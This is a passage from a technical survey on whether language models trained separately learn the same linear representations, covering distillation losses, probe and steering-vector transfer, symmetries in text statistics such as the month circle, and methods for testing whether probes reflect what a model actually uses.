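| Teacher | 0.915 | 0.923 | – | – |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 0.929 | 0.055 | 0.645 | 0.42 |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 0.922 | 0.747 | 0.151 | 0.99 |
| Student trained on squared logit differences | 0.919 | 0.724 | 0.173 | 0.99 |

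The student trained on KL divergence was slightly better than its teacher at identifying species, but its accuracy on attributes was close to chance (0.03). The other students kept most of the attribute information, even though they were also trained only on predictions about species. The teacher's relative scores for unlikely species must therefore have contained that information.

The student trained on KL divergence ended with a divergence about four times that of the other two, so this result does not show that a student can lose a concept while its KL divergence is tiny. In a test with ordinary photographs in 100 classes, the KL student did have the lowest divergence, 1.29 against 1.33 and 1.32, but its mean canonical correlation was 0.52, compared with 0.77 and 0.76 for the others. All three divergences are large, however, so this test also provides little evidence about models whose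 predictions nearly agree.

None of these experiments, including a third on artificial points in a plane, involved text. Nielsen and colleagues leave language models to future work and warn that matching every logit could make a student learn the teacher's noise about unlikely tokens. The results are a good reason to test a distilled language model for each concept that matters, even if its predictions look as good as the teacher's.

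### How similar separately trained language models are

The guarantees are so weak that measurements on real models matter more. In an early test in 2020, Roeder and colleagues found that the last layers of four GPT-2 models matched better than earlier layers. Similarity scores need a baseline, because any two sets of vectors agree somewhat after a linear fit. If we shuffle which text goes with which vector in one model, the average squared canonical correlation is d/(n − 1) for n texts and vectors of d numbers. With 2,000 texts, that is 0.008 for vectors of 16 numbers but 0.38 for vectors of 768. Layers with the same number of dimensions have the same baseline, so it would not explain why the last layers matched better.

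Huh and colleagues made a broader claim in 2024 with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Nielsen and colleagues note that even the original study found only limited convergence with standard linear measures and more with a measure of shared nearest neighbours. Gröger and colleagues explain part of this contrast. If the vectors are unrelated, two lists of k nearest neighbours among n texts are expected to share a fraction k/(n − 1) of their entries, which is about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,000 texts. This fraction does not depend on how many coordinates the vectors have. For measures based on all the coordinates, the score expected from unrelated vectors grows with the number of coordinates.

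Their correction is to shuffle the texts many times, recompute the score each time, and count only agreement above what shuffling usually produces. If a study reports the best match among all pairs of layers, each shuffle must also search all pairs. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs of layers, so the highest score can be high by chance alone.

Only the agreement on nearest neighbours survived this correction. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that the contrast is hard to interpret because the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale. *From Plato to Aristotle* describes that study's conclusion as convergence in structure rather than geometry.

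This debate is only indirectly relevant to the linear theorem, which does not determine which texts are nearest neighbours. Much of the evidence also comes from comparing image models with language models, and the two do not predict the same tokens. For the theorem, the most relevant comparison is between language models with the same vocabulary and training data.

*PolyPythias* (2025) found that token representations in Pythia models stayed similar across random seeds, measured by how much information probes could extract from them. Equal probe scores are weak evidence that two models' representations are linearly related, because each model gets its own probe. A stronger test is to fit a linear map between the two models' representations of ordinary text, then use it to carry a concept direction from one model to the other.

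*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) describes how to transfer steering vectors and probes from one model to another. We apply a map from the first model to the second to transfer a steering vector, but multiply a probe by the transpose of a map from the second model back to the first. When the models' vectors have different numbers of dimensions, neither map is the inverse of the other, so we have to fit both. We must not fit either map on texts chosen for the concept, because the fit could then create the agreement we are testing for.

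In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), probes transferred from a 70-million-parameter Pythia model to a 160-million-parameter one were about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model. Steering was less reliable. Vectors that made a small Gemma model answer in another language mostly worked either well or poorly in a larger one, depending on the language. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) moved steering vectors between Llama 3 models and between GPT-2 models of different sizes, and the vectors usually had similar effects. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) also steered a larger Gemma model with vectors from a smaller one. Transferring the features of a sparse autoencoder worked better than transferring the raw vectors.

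Successful transfer is better evidence about a concept than a high overall similarity score. In the four-word example, the overall correlation is 0.5, but a gender probe transfers perfectly and a royalty probe fails. The transfer studies don't test the theorem directly, because they mostly use vectors from earlier layers and models from the same family, but they show that separately trained models can agree on some concepts far more closely than KL divergence would guarantee. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that something else, perhaps the early phase of training, may explain this agreement.

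### What rare words and rare concepts imply

Agreement is likely to be worst for rare words, because errors in their probabilities add so little to the training loss. Suppose a word has a true probability of 0.0001 in some context and a model gives it 0.00001. This error raises the expected loss by only 0.00014. If the true probability is 0.5, getting the odds wrong by a factor of ten raises the loss by 0.55, nearly 4,000 times as much. Yet the log-odds, which the linear theorem depends on, are wrong by almost the same amount in both cases.

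Fehlauer and colleagues found the expected pattern in the Pythia models. The runs' predictions came to agree closely when the next token was common, but ended training further apart than they had begun when it was rare. Predictions also agreed better before function words, such as *the* or *she*, than before nouns, verbs and adjectives. A gender direction computed from pronouns may therefore be more stable across training runs than one computed from nouns.

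The loss can also be insensitive to a feature that is common but soon obvious from the text. Cai and Shi show this for masked prediction, in which a model fills in hidden parts of a text. If the visible part always reveals whether the text is code or prose, a model can have almost the lowest possible loss and still be badly wrong about how common code is. A next-token predictor has to guess at the start of each document, but a wrong estimate there adds little to the average loss. Suppose half of all documents are code and a model's predictions imply 80 per cent. The error adds 0.22 to the loss per document, or 0.0002 per token for a document of 1,000 tokens. A model's posterior can therefore be inaccurate in ambiguous passages even when its average loss is close to the minimum.

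Rare tokens need not prevent a researcher from identifying context vectors. The proof of the exact theorem uses only d + 1 tokens, and the researcher could choose common ones. Nielsen and colleagues conjecture that their distance would still work on a sufficiently varied subset of tokens. But a token that is common overall can be very unlikely after a particular text, so choosing common tokens would reduce the problem without removing it.

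Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, provide the best evidence on how much text a model needs before linear structure forms. For each factual relation, they used eight examples to build a linear map plus a constant from the subject's vector in a middle layer to the final vector that predicts the answer. They then used the map to edit the subject's vector and measured how often the model switched to the intended answer. They called a relation nearly perfectly linear if the model switched more than 90 per cent of the time.

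| Model | Average number of times subject and answer occur together before the relation is nearly perfectly linear |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | about 4,000 |

The success rate had a correlation of 0.82 with how often subject and answer occurred together, compared with 0.66 for the subject alone and 0.59 for the answer alone. Merullo and colleagues checked OLMo at eight points in training, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens, and found that how often the two had occurred together so far mattered, not the stage of training. The smaller OLMo model needed more examples, but three models are too few to establish an effect of size.

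Results for one relation suggest that frequency affects more than a model's accuracy on the facts. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84 per cent of the time, but edits with the linear map worked only 44 per cent of the time. Stars and their constellations occurred together about 21 times on average. Only one other relation, between companies and their products, had a similarly large gap, and it was also rare. For most relations, accuracy and linearity rose together, so the study cannot fully separate the two. The evidence is also correlational, since nobody trained models on the same facts at different frequencies.

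These thresholds are for facts and may not carry over to concepts such as gender, which many words express. But they are a reason to doubt that a direction found with *king* and *queen* also works for the rarer *abbot* and *abbess*. They also show that a model can answer questions about a rare relation without representing it linearly, so a failed linear test does not mean the model lacks the information.

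### What to measure instead

No trained model meets the theorem's conditions, but a researcher can measure how far a pair of models departs from them.

| Assumption | What to measure | What would weaken the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Equal predictions | Average squared difference between centred logits on new text, for common and rare tokens separately | A difference that is large compared with the variance of the logits, even if the KL divergence is small |
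| Sufficiently varied vectors | How far the token differences and context vectors extend in each direction | Directions in which they hardly extend at all, where small errors in log-odds allow large differences between vectors |
| An exact linear map | Error of a map fitted on some texts and tested on others | An error close to the one obtained after shuffling the texts |
| A single best solution | The same scores for several random seeds | Scores that vary widely between seeds |
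| Unlimited data | How often the concept's words occur, and occur together, in the training text | Success only on the common words |

Comparing logits requires models with the same tokens, so Fehlauer and colleagues could not compare different model families. A linear map between context vectors can be fitted even when the tokens differ. When both models' vectors are available, fitting this map directly is better, because the measured error is more informative than a bound on it. The logit distance is more useful when a developer releases log probabilities but keeps the vectors private, or as an objective for training a student model.

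The most direct test of a claim about one concept is to transfer its probe from one model to another. The researcher should fit the map on general text, using many more texts than the vectors have dimensions, and compare the transferred probe with one trained on the second model. If the second model's own probe works and the transferred one fails, both models contain the information but the map does not match their directions. If both probes fail only on rare words, the models may have seen too little text containing those words.

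## Testing whether text can tell two concepts apart

Some differences between concepts leave no trace in text, so no amount of training can recover them. Let σ be an exchange of words, such as every *left* for every *right*, and let σ(t) be the text t after the exchange. This exchange is a *symmetry of the text statistics* if

p(σ(t)) = p(t)

for every text t. If there is such a symmetry, nothing that a model learns from the text can settle which of the exchanged words goes with which part of the world. The model still uses each word as speakers do, so its predictions don't suffer.

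### A language of four words

Suppose a language has two adjectives, *zorby* and *flinny*, and two nouns, *tarb* and *pell*. One adjective means wet and the other dry, and one noun means frog and the other lizard. The table shows how often each phrase occurs before and after we swap both the adjectives and the nouns.

| Phrase | Balanced | Balanced, after the swap | Unbalanced | Unbalanced, after the swap |
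|---|---|---|---|---|
| zorby tarb | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| zorby pell | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| flinny tarb | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| flinny pell | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The swap is a symmetry of the balanced language. Two communities could use the same four words with opposite meanings, so that *zorby tarb* means wet frog in one and dry lizard in the other. If both communities talk about wet frogs and dry lizards equally often, they produce every phrase with the same probability. Any learning method that receives only text will give the same result in both, so any guess it makes about what *tarb* means will be wrong in one of them. A model's predictions are equally good in both communities. For example, it gives *tarb* a probability of 0.8 after *zorby*, just as the speakers do.

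Swapping only the adjectives is not a symmetry, because it would make *zorby tarb* rare. The text therefore shows that *zorby* goes with *tarb*. Someone who knows that wet animals are mostly frogs could work out all four words after seeing just one labelled animal.

In the unbalanced language, someone who knows that wet frogs outnumber dry lizards doesn't need even that one label, because they can match the more common phrase, *zorby tarb*, to wet frogs. This assumes that people mention animals in proportion to their numbers, which they may not. The text alone gives each word a distinct role, but that may not be enough to give the word a meaning, since some philosophers argue that any scheme of reference can be permuted.

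A symmetry also constrains a model's vectors. If a model predicts perfectly, we can build a second model that applies σ to every context and token before computing their vectors. It makes the same predictions as the original, so under the diversity condition the linear identifiability theorem gives an invertible matrix A with

f(σ(x)) = A f(x)

for every context x. In the balanced language, the log-odds of *tarb* against *pell* are 1.39 after *zorby* and −1.39 after *flinny*. A model can store these as its one-number context vectors, and then A is simply −1. In the unbalanced language the log-odds are 1.61 and −1.10, and no single number turns each into the other.

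Now suppose the symmetry moves twelve words in a cycle. Applying it twelve times brings every word back to its starting place, so A¹² must be the identity. In suitable coordinates, a matrix like this can only rotate planes by multiples of 30 degrees and leave the remaining directions unchanged or flip them. We can therefore expect twelve words with interchangeable roles in a cycle to lie on circles.

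### Why the months form a circle

The months come close to this case. In their 2026 paper on symmetry, Karkada and colleagues counted how often words occur within 16 words of each other in English Wikipedia, using about 2.7 billion words of text. For two months i and j, they computed

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½(P_ij + P_i P_j)]

where P_ij is the probability that the two words occur together and P_i and P_j are their separate probabilities. This quantity is zero if the words occur together only as often as chance predicts, and it is close to their pointwise mutual information. They found that it depends almost entirely on the interval between the months, so January and February have about the same value as November and December.

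Word2vec-style training finds vectors whose dot products reproduce these values as closely as possible. The four seasons illustrate why this leads to a circle. Suppose M is 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) have exactly these dot products and are evenly spaced around a circle.

For twelve months, write C(d) for the value of M at an interval of d months. Each row of the table is then the row above it shifted by one place. If we multiply such a table by a wave that goes round the year k times, we get the same wave back with a different height:

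Σ_j C(i − j) cos(2πkj/12) = λ_k cos(2πki/12)

The waves are therefore the table's eigenvectors, and λ_k measures how strongly each one contributes. If none of the λ_k is negative and the vectors are long enough, the vector for month m begins

√(λ₁/6) (cos 30m°, sin 30m°)

followed by similar pairs for waves that go round twice a year, three times a year and so on. C(d) falls off roughly exponentially with the interval, which makes slow waves larger than fast ones. The once-a-year wave is thus the most prominent, and a plot of the two main directions shows a circle. Karkada and colleagues found the circle in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the internal vectors of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They had to leave *May* out when choosing the directions for the word vectors, because the word has another meaning.

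The same reasoning applies to years and places. If the co-occurrence of two US states depends only on the distance between them, the main directions are waves that vary slowly across the map. A sum of enough of these waves approximates latitude or longitude, which explains why linear probes can recover coordinates from a model's vectors. In the idealised theory, the squared error of a probe that uses r directions shrinks in proportion to 1/r for positions along a line and 1/√r for positions on a map.

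### Why the circle survives without pairs of months

The circle doesn't depend on sentences that mention two months. Karkada and colleagues tested this by changing the table of counts, although the abstract describes removing the sentences themselves. They set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to what chance would produce, which made M zero for each pair. Word vectors with 1,000 numbers still placed the months in a circle in the correct order.

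The change affected only 144 of the table's 625 million entries. As with pairs like *king* and *queen*, the rest of the vocabulary supplies the missing information. *Ski* occurs more often near *December* than near *August*, while *beach* and *hurricane* occur more often near *August*. The months again formed a circle in a much smaller table with the twelve months and ten seasonal words. They lost their correct order when the number words from *one* to *seventeen* replaced the seasonal words. The error fell roughly with the square root of the number of seasonal words.

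### Chords and stars

In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) proved a version of the argument that covers not only cycles but any finite group of exchanges, and some continuous groups, such as the rotations of a sphere. The group determines which patterns the vectors can contain, and the text determines the size of each. For the months, they used a smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. The average value for each interval explained 87 per cent of the variation between individual pairs of months, and neighbouring months were typically 31 degrees apart, close to the predicted 30.

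Their most interesting example for this question is the 24 major and minor chords in Bach's 371 chorales. Transposition moves every chord up by the same amount, and inversion turns the music upside down, which exchanges major chords with minor ones. A table of M for the 24 chords has 300 different entries, but one that stays the same under both operations has only 19. Averaging the real table down to those 19 numbers explained 82.2 per cent of its variation, compared with 83.0 per cent for the 26 numbers needed when only transposition must leave the table unchanged. By this measure, major and minor chords are almost interchangeable in the chorales. The resulting vectors form the circle of fifths, a standard diagram in music theory, and matched the prediction with an average cosine of 0.98.

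For stars and constellations, the predicted shape is a sphere. Storan and colleagues reanalysed vectors for 188 of them from Mistral Large 2, a 123-billion-parameter model, and found an average cosine of 0.92 with their true positions, compared with 0.12 when the names were shuffled. Word vectors from four stargazing guides reached 0.55, compared with 0.22 when shuffled. The guides contain only 131,000 words, and simulations suggested that 32 to 64 times as much text would match the model's accuracy. The Wikipedia sample is 130 times as long as the guides, but co-occurrence in it was unrelated to position in the sky because most of the names usually referred to something else.

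### How many relabellings are left

We cannot identify which point on the circle is January from statistics that depend only on the distance between months round the circle. These statistics stay the same if we move every label along by the same number of places, which gives 12 possibilities, or if we also reverse the direction. They are therefore consistent with 24 of the 12! (479,001,600) possible relabellings, or about one in 20 million, but a shift of even one place would give every month the wrong name.

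Other arrangements allow fewer ways to swap names without changing the distances. For a line of equally spaced years, the only way is to reverse the order. The distances between US states are so irregular that any swap would change some of them. However, a map and its mirror image have the same distances, so we could use distances to identify which point is Texas, but not to determine whether Texas is east or west of Florida.

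A few other words are enough to choose among the 24 arrangements of the months. *Christmas* identifies December, but the circle could still be reversed around December, which would swap October and February. *Halloween* rules out this reversal by identifying October. *Snow* also helps, although it would mislead someone who used English weather to interpret Argentine text.

Seasonal words such as *Christmas* can distinguish the months only if they have no counterparts elsewhere in the year. In Karkada and colleagues' theoretical model, seasonal words are spread evenly through the year, so shifting them and the months together changes nothing. But English has no word that relates to June as *Christmas* does to December.

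The count of 24 also applies only to co-occurrence after dividing by each word's frequency. If *May* is more common than *February*, exchanging them changes the probability of real texts, even if M stays the same. Co-occurrence ignores word order, which a next-token predictor uses. Lists of months run from January to December, which rules out the reversed circle and distinguishes January as the usual first item. The month circle in a model's vectors is therefore evidence that one statistic is approximately symmetric, not that the text as a whole is.

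### Left and right

Martin Gardner, in *The Ambidextrous Universe* (1964), asked whether we could explain the word *left* to the inhabitants of a distant planet using only coded pulses. He called this the Ozma problem, after an early search for radio signals from other worlds. We may describe anything and ask the inhabitants to do any experiment, but there must be no asymmetric object that both we and they can see. Describing geometry does not help, because every statement about distances and angles is also true of the mirror image.

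Physics turned out to provide an answer. In 1957 Chien-Shiung Wu and colleagues reported that spinning cobalt nuclei emit more electrons from one end than from the other. The mirror image of this experiment does not occur in nature, so the inhabitants could repeat it and work out which side we call left. (If their planet consisted of antimatter, they would get it the wrong way round.)

Telling left from right is easier for a language model in one respect, because English text contains many facts that distinguish them. Most people write with their right hand, the heart leans to the left, and *right* also means correct. Swapping *left* and *right* throughout English text would therefore produce many improbable sentences. Someone who could observe people could also use the facts about hands and hearts to find out which side is which. They could not do this with a text that describes only grids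 and turns.

### *i* and −*i*

The imaginary unit *i* and its negative, −*i*, both have a square of −1. Replacing every *i* with −*i* turns each complex number a + b*i* into a − b*i* and preserves all sums and products. For example, (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) = 5 stays true, with its two factors exchanged. So any polynomial equation with real coefficients that holds for *i* also holds for −*i*.

Robert Brandom used this symmetry against Gottlob Frege in *The Significance of Complex Numbers for Frege's Philosophy of Mathematics* (1996). Frege required anyone who introduces a name for a number to settle which object it names. Brandom argued that nobody can do this for *i*, because every description of *i* that does not already use *i* or −*i* also fits −*i*.

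Mathematical writing is still far from symmetric. Authors write *i* much more often than −*i*, and each field has its own conventions for where the minus sign goes, so a model can easily learn that the two expressions have different roles. Unlike the facts about handedness, these conventions do not correspond to any difference between the numbers, since mathematicians could have made the opposite choice everywhere. A clear difference in how two words are used is therefore not always evidence of a difference in what they describe.

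### Inverted colours

In the seventeenth century, John Locke imagined that two people might use colour words in the same way even though one sees violet where the other sees yellow. If this swap preserved every similarity between colours, neither their speech nor their judgements would reveal it.

C. L. Hardin replied in *Color for Philosophers* (1988) that colour space is too asymmetrical for this. The purest yellow is much lighter than the purest blue, and darkening yellow produces brown, which looks like a different colour, while dark blue still looks blue. Exchanging yellow and blue would therefore change which colours people call light or similar. Exchanging red and green is harder to rule out. Stephen Palmer examined which exchanges would preserve the main relations between colours in *Color, Consciousness, and the Isomorphism Constraint* (1999), and noted that colour names can rule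 out those that remain. English has the basic words *orange* for mixtures of red with yellow and *purple* for mixtures of red with blue, but no basic words for the corresponding mixtures of green.

This reply depends on measurable facts, so we can test it by removing the labels from two sets of colour judgements and trying to match them again. Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023) did this for people and language models, using 93 colours, in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*. The human similarity ratings came from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red–green colour blindness. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the same pairs from HEX codes, which specify the amounts of red, green and blue. A search algorithm looked for the pairing of the two sets that made the similarities agree best, without using colour names. Two standard colour systems,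 RGB and LAB, served as controls.

| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Correlation between the similarities | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB colour system | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB colour system | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red–green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

Random matching would pair 1.08 per cent of the 93 colours correctly. GPT-4's result supports Hardin, because if red and green could be exchanged almost perfectly, the algorithm would have had a second pairing that was almost as good. However, the sample of colours might be uneven, which would also help the algorithm choose between the pairings. The LAB result shows that the correlation can be high even when almost no individual colours are matched correctly.

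It is less clear how much of this structure GPT-4 learned from text. Kawakita and colleagues point out that GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in both size and use of visual input. GPT-3.5 mostly matched colours to similar ones instead of the same ones, so its structure was roughly right but not precise enough to determine which label belongs to which colour.

### Choosing an orientation from a few examples

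In an earlier experiment, Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, described small worlds to GPT-2 and GPT-3 in text. For directions, the model saw a grid of zeros with a single 1 and had to name the position of the 1. For colours, it saw three numbers and had to name the matching colour. The prompt gave labelled examples for some of the words, such as *north* and *east*, and the test used others, such as *south* and *west*.

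The models might have memorised which numbers go with *red*. To check this, Patel and Pavlick also rotated the worlds, so that *north* might mean east and *east* might mean south, or swapped pairs such as *left* and *right*. These changes preserved the relations between the words. In a third condition, they assigned the words at random, which destroyed the relations. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters.

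| Words | Original world | Rotated world | Random world | Guessing among the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Eight compass directions | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 367 colours | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

GPT-3 did almost equally well in the original and rotated worlds, so it used relations between the words and needed only a few examples to set their orientation. The accuracies are low, even with lenient scoring that accepted *red* for *deep tuscan red*. The GPT-2 models scored close to chance on directions. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but the rotated world is still a good control for separating knowledge of a structure from knowledge of its labels.

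### Matching two spaces without any pairs

Matching a model's vectors to another model's, or to pictures, without labelled pairs is a more demanding test. Balestriero and LeCun (2026) prove in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* that averages and covariances cannot determine how to rotate one set of whitened vectors onto another, because every rotation leaves these statistics the same. For vectors of k numbers, k labelled pairs are generally enough. Without pairs, only the finer shape of the two clouds of vectors can help, for the same reason that independent component analysis needs a cloud that is not round. *King*, *queen*, *man* and *woman* would still be ambiguous, because the square they form looks the same after a quarter turn.

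Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, matched the spaces of text-embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector. They gave their method, vec2vec, a million vectors from each of two models, using different passages for each model. Vec2vec trains one network to translate vectors between the two spaces and another to detect translated vectors. The translator must also preserve the dot products between passages' vectors, and translating a vector there and back must nearly recover the original. They tested whether a translated vector was closer to the target model's vector for the same passage than to any other vector in a batch, usually of 8,192.

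| Test | Correct passage ranked first |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text, models with different architectures | 82–100% |
| Medical records, models with different architectures | 1–60% |
| Ordinary text, to or from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions | 0–72% |
| Ordinary text, only 50,000 vectors from one of the models | 81% |
| Ordinary text, only 10,000 vectors from one of the models | 1% |

The success on ordinary text and the failures elsewhere show that the clouds can be irregular enough to have essentially one good match, but that this depends heavily on the data. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. Removing any one of the main training objectives they tested reduced accuracy to zero. Models with the same underlying architecture often needed no translation at all, so their high scores are not evidence of successful matching.

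Matching words to pictures more closely resembles connecting language with the world. In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) averaged the vectors of many pictures for each class, such as cats or airplanes. They then compared the similarities between these averages with the similarities between the class names. With ten classes, the best combinations of models matched 80 per cent of the names correctly on one data set and 100 per cent on another. Accuracy fell with more classes, even though the researchers had used the correct answers to select classes that should match well.

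Finding the best match is also hard. On one ten-class problem, two search methods that found a good match but not the best one labelled 33.5 and 38 per cent of the classes correctly, while methods that found the best match labelled them all correctly. Schnaus and colleagues say symmetry is another obstacle, because several matches can be equally good. Some abstract concepts, such as freedom of speech, may have no counterpart among the pictures.

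Newer results are better but uneven. Balestriero and LeCun reran a later matching method on separate sets of pictures and captions, then used the resulting map to classify new pictures into ten classes. Accuracy was 83.4 per cent when the captions were represented by Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. It was only 25.5 per cent with a next-token predictor of 109 million parameters, because the matching failed in half of the runs. A model of that same size, trained on the same texts but to give similar vectors to different descriptions of one picture, reached 86.0 per cent. Text alone can therefore contain enough structure for a match, but whether a model's vectors capture that structure depends on the model's size and training.

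### How much a slight asymmetry helps

Exact symmetry is probably very rare in real text, because every text would have to be exactly as common as its exchanged version. Even the best examples are only approximate. Karkada and colleagues found that the two world wars distort the otherwise smooth curve of years, because Wikipedia has so many articles about them. Storan and colleagues expect many families of words to lack even approximate symmetry of this kind.

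Near-symmetry is a more realistic problem because a learner with limited text may not notice the difference. Suppose someone knows how common wet frogs and dry lizards are and wants to decide between the two ways of matching the four invented words to them. The average evidence from each phrase is the KL divergence between the true table and the swapped one.

| Probability of *zorby tarb* | Probability of *flinny pell* | Average evidence per phrase | Phrases needed for odds of 1,000 to 1 |
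|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.10 | about 70 |
| 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.0010 | about 6,900 |
| 0.401 | 0.399 | 0.000010 | about 690,000 |

Detecting an asymmetry that is ten times smaller requires a hundred times as much text. A large training set has enough text for common words, since it contains them millions of times and many separate clues add up, as the seasonal words do for the months. But two villages that appear only in a list of a region's villages may be interchangeable for any model trained on that text.

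Training also puts little pressure on a model to learn a slight asymmetry. If the true probabilities are 0.41 and 0.39, a model that predicts 0.40 for both has a loss only 0.00025 higher per phrase. A small model might never learn the difference, even if its training text contains more than enough evidence.

A researcher can estimate how well a trained model separates two words by swapping them throughout new text and measuring how much the loss rises. For a model that has learned the unbalanced language perfectly, swapping both pairs raises the loss by 0.10 per phrase. For the balanced language, the swap does not raise the loss. A clear rise means that the model has learned different roles for the two words, but the difference may lie in how people write rather than in what they are writing about, as it does with *i* and −*i*.

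## Deciding whether a decodable concept is one the model has

The softmax makes the log-odds between any two tokens a linear function of the context vector. A passage that has used curly quotation marks will almost certainly keep using them, so a good model's log-odds of a curly mark against a straight one will be high. A linear probe can therefore detect the passage's quotation-mark style from the context vector. It can likewise detect British spelling, missing capital letters, or that the last word was "Los". Anything that reliably shifts the odds between some tokens should be linearly decodable, whether or not anyone would call it a concept.

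The theory therefore predicts that probes will succeed for almost any property that affects the next word, so a successful probe is weak evidence that a model has a concept. The probe may also be detecting the wrong property, such as quotation marks instead of fiction. Stronger evidence has to show that the success comes from the model and not from the probe, that the model uses the information, that the state can be wrong, and that the concept combines with others in new cases.

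### What a probe can learn by itself

Researchers train a probe on labelled examples, so it may learn the task from the labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the vectors preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. They measured how well probes do this with control tasks, which give each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so *dog* might always be labelled an adverb. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. The table gives results, in per cent, for the first layer of ELMo, an older language model.

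| Task | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Which word each word depends on | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

All three part-of-speech probes are about equally accurate on the real labels, but the large network could memorise nearly any labelling. In the last row, the large network did slightly better on an invented grammar than on English. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

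Subtracting the control score does not fully correct for what the probe learns by itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels remove ambiguity. In English, *love* can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the ideal probe for that task only memorises each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) adds that accuracy on random labels falls substantially when the vectors come from an untrained model, so the control score depends on the model as well as on the probe. For a property like gender, which most words keep in every context, a simpler safeguard is to test the probe on words absent from its training set.

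### Separating the model from the probe in a grid world

In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) solve the problem more rigorously, for a world whose rules they know completely. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on a million texts. Each text gives the first and last states of an 8-by-8 grid, followed by a program of 6 to 10 actions that takes a robot from one to the other. The states in between never appear. They then trained probes to recover, after each action, the robot's position, its direction and whether it faces a rock.

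A probe could succeed because the model tracks the robot, or because the model's vectors record only the list of actions and the probe learns from its own labels what "turn left" does. To distinguish these cases, Jin and Rinard trained a second probe on the same vectors with labels from an altered world, in which "turn right" means turn left, "turn left" means move, and "move" means turn right. The second probe's task is equally hard, but it gets no help from what the model has learned about the real meanings.

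Let acc(A, B) be the probe's accuracy when the model's texts come from world A and the probe's labels come from world B. Let W be the real world and W′ the altered one. The model's contribution is the accuracy that would disappear if the model had learned from W′ instead, which is acc(W, W) − acc(W′, W). Measuring this directly would mean training a second language model. But if acc(W, W′) is at least as large as acc(W′, W), then

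acc(W, W) − acc(W′, W) ≥ acc(W, W) − acc(W, W′)

and the right-hand side needs only a second probe. Jin and Rinard argue that the condition holds because the three actions play symmetrical roles for a language model.

| States probed | Hidden layers in probe | Accuracy | Advantage over altered labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| After actions 6–10 | 1 | about 48% | about 12 points |
| After actions 6–10 | 2 | about 51% | about 15 points |
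| After actions 1–5 and 11–15 | 1 | about 52% | about 4 points |
| After actions 1–5 and 11–15 | 2 | about 58% | about 7 points |

The states after actions 6 to 10 sometimes appeared in training as the last state of a program, while the others never did. The advantage over altered labels suggests that the model has more information about the states that appeared in training, whereas accuracy alone suggests the opposite. The advantage also shows that most of the accuracy could have come from the probe, although the method gives only a lower bound on the model's share.

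The result depends on the choice of altered world. When Jin and Rinard swapped only left and right, the advantage was around zero, because the altered robot usually follows a mirror image of the real path and most of the labels are nearly the same. They therefore treat a positive result as evidence but do not treat a null result as a refutation.

The method is hard to apply to natural language. Jin and Rinard give the example of a world where "dog" is an adverb, and nobody can say what text would look like in it. The method also doesn't show whether the model uses the robot's position when it writes a program.

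### Whether the model uses the information

One way to test whether a model has a decodable concept is to delete that information and see how the model's predictions change. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) with BERT, a Google model that fills in hidden words. They trained a linear classifier for a property, removed the directions it relied on from every vector, and repeated this until no such classifier could beat guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the altered vectors. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

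A probe predicted with 85 per cent accuracy whether a word begins a phrase, compared with 59 per cent for guessing. Yet removing this information changed BERT's accuracy only from 94.0 to 94.2 per cent. Across six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance to BERT was 0.085, though six is too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

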